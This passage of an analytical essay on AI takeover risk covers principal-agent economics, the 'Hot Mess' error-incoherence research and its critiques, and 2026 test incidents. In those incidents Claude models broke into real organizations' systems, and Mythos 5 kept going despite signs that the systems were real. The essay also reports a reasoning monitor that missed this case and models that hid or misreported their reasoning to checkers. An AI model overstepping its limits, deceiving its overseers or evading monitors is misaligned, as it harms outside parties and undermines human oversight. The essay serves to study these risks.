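The weak point is that developers can't safely test how an AI would behave if it had a chance to seize power. They can safely test it only when it has no such chance, and an AI that was waiting for one would behave well in those tests. Strange motives also make its behavior harder to predict. Carlsmith admits all this, and he says that relying on strange drives to restrain an AI smarter than humans "seems extremely dangerous". He published the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he was speaking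 for himself.

Some theorists think that human value is fragile, meaning that anyone who pursued slightly wrong values with enormous power would create a world worth almost nothing. In an appendix, Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for this also apply to small differences between two humans, or between one person's values at 20 and at 50. Two neighbors who agree about everything in daily life might weigh happiness and freedom a little differently, and if one of them could remake the world, the other might find the result horrifying.

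If that is right, human organizations are safe partly because no human has ever had unlimited power. Shared values are enough among people who have to live with one another, but they might not restrain someone with that much power. Carlsmith grants that AIs will probably differ from humans much more than humans differ from each other, so the comparison reduces the apparent difference in risk between humans and AIs but doesn't eliminate it.

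He also notes that the classic argument for AI takeover applies even to an AI that shares human ideals perfectly. Such an AI could still conclude that it would run the world better than we do, and find an honorable way to take charge. Alien goals would then have less effect on whether an AI took over than on what it did afterwards, which would matter a great deal to the people living under it.

### What economists know about selfish agents

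In economists' models of the principal-agent problem, the agents usually don't care about the principal at all. They work for pay and cut corners when nobody can see. If such agents do only limited damage, an organization can manage without shared values as long as it can monitor them and reward them sensibly.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument about AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that automated systems would come to run society by chasing easily measured targets, and that some would seek influence for its own sake. Eventually people might be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems go wrong together. Hanson replied that economists had studied unreliable agents at length and had not found that smarter ones cause more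 trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the people they act for still suffer only modest losses. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king choosing people to manage his kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the boy would do worse with cleverer managers.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, looked for models that fit the case better. They searched extensively, consulted specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The fear about superhuman AI is that it will do something nobody thought of, so these models exclude that danger by assumption. Christiano told them that he expected AI systems to build up influence from ordinary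 gains and use it later, rather than take an unusually large share in any single job. The models leave out that later use, just as they would count an employee's wages but not the harm if she bought a gun with them and shot her employer.

The models also usually assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson attribute this criticism to Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, though they think it matters less while AIs are about as clever as people. Young kings have sometimes lacked the protection of courts. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and his uncle and protector took the throne from him within three months. But many adult rulers have also lost their thrones to their advisers, so Edward's fate doesn't show that a gap in ability was to blame.

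Hanson answered that people can attack any economic theory by listing its assumptions, and that he had only said the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different. His point is fair but limited. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) agrees with him that principal-agent research is the right tool. It argues that AI researchers have recently coined new names for forms of hidden disloyalty that economists had already defined. But studies of principals who can see what their agents are doing and stop them offer little reassurance when a principal can do neither.

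### Failures that serve no goal

An AI could also do a lot of damage without wanting anything in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI models' error is consistent and how much is random. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all from variance. The first model appears to have the wrong target, while the second appears inconsistent. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

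Hägele and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba the same exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions many times. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but, in some experiments, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

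If they are right, accident research would be a better guide to AI than the objection allows. Their results also bear on whether copies of a model fail together. When the researchers averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. A second copy can therefore help catch random mistakes, but not a mistake that every copy makes, such as an alien goal. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that more capable models make more similar errors, so using models from different companies might help less than one would hope.

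The paper drew sharp criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that the paper measures incoherence only as the share of a model's error that is random. A model that almost never makes a mistake would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, and it could still be very good at pursuing a harmful goal. He also noted that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains the main result differently, suggesting that some questions may have more answers that look plausible after long reasoning, whichever model is answering.

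One of the researchers replied that their use of "coherence" had confused people and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superhuman AI. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The finding about long tasks is still interesting, but the models date from 2025 and the tasks gave them little chance to pursue a secret goal. The experiments show that AI systems can fail like a badly run factory, but not that more capable systems will fail only in that way.

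Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, proposed the hot mess theory in 2023. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he suggested that what an agent can achieve is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability that works toward the same goal. A very able AI could then be dangerous even if most of its effort was wasted.

### When a test reached real systems

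Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved both human error and misaligned AI. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but someone had set up an outside company's test environment wrongly, leaving it connected to the internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The models were also running without their usual safeguards, which is normal for such tests. In four incidents, models got into the systems of real organizations.

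TechSpot reports that Anthropic called this "a failure of operational security", and in its first account in July the company treated it mainly as an operational problem. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models themselves for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to risk harm to finish the exercise.

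The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might be doing harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. People at NASA who had explained away one warning after another also found it hard to see what the next one meant. NORAD made the opposite error in 1979, when it mistook a simulation for a real attack.

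None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Yet Mythos 5 behaved much as people fear an AI with alien goals would. When one workaround failed, it tried others until one worked. An ordinary assignment can evidently produce this kind of persistence if the agent cares too little about anyone outside the task. One could call this a mild alien goal, since the model gave too little weight to harming strangers, but it also resembles a SAC officer's devotion to his readiness score.

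The harm required both the human mistake and the model's recklessness. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Suppose that one test in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake. Harm would then occur in eight tests out of 10,000 with the older model and three with the newer ones. Preventing nine out of ten of the mistakes would bring the older model's figure below one. In this situation, better values and better isolation each reduce the harm, and each still helps when the other is improved.

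An AI that wanted to escape would look for the open connection instead of finding it by chance, and it might behave perfectly whenever the connection was closed. The human mistake would then matter more, because the AI would be more likely to find and use it.

The incidents also show that copies of a model can fail together, but don't always. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target. A research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually kept going. Anthropic also tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning for signs of recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's first search of its records had also missed one of the four incidents.

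Anthropic has an interest in how this story comes out. It has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate.

### Staff who fear their own models

By November 2026, some employees of the leading AI companies were worried about both the models and their employers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Researchers had found these models very hard to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to the people checking them.

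Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is a worry about parochial interest, which would be familiar to the engineers at Thiokol, whereas the earlier worry is about alien goals or something close to them. If both are justified, people who don't want anyone to die could still release an AI whose goals don't include keeping people alive.

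This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and "many employees" could mean a small minority. Executives may also know things that the worried researchers don't. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. The companies' actions under commercial pressure will be better evidence than these statements, since Thiokol also held back at first, but only for a few hours.

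Boisjoly thought he was protecting seven other people. If AI researchers are right about the danger, they and their families are among the people at risk, so even a selfish employee has a reason to speak up. Speaking up may not be enough, since most researchers don't decide what the company trains or releases.

They also disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and one of its own test incidents supports this, because the research model that broke into other people's systems was used only internally.
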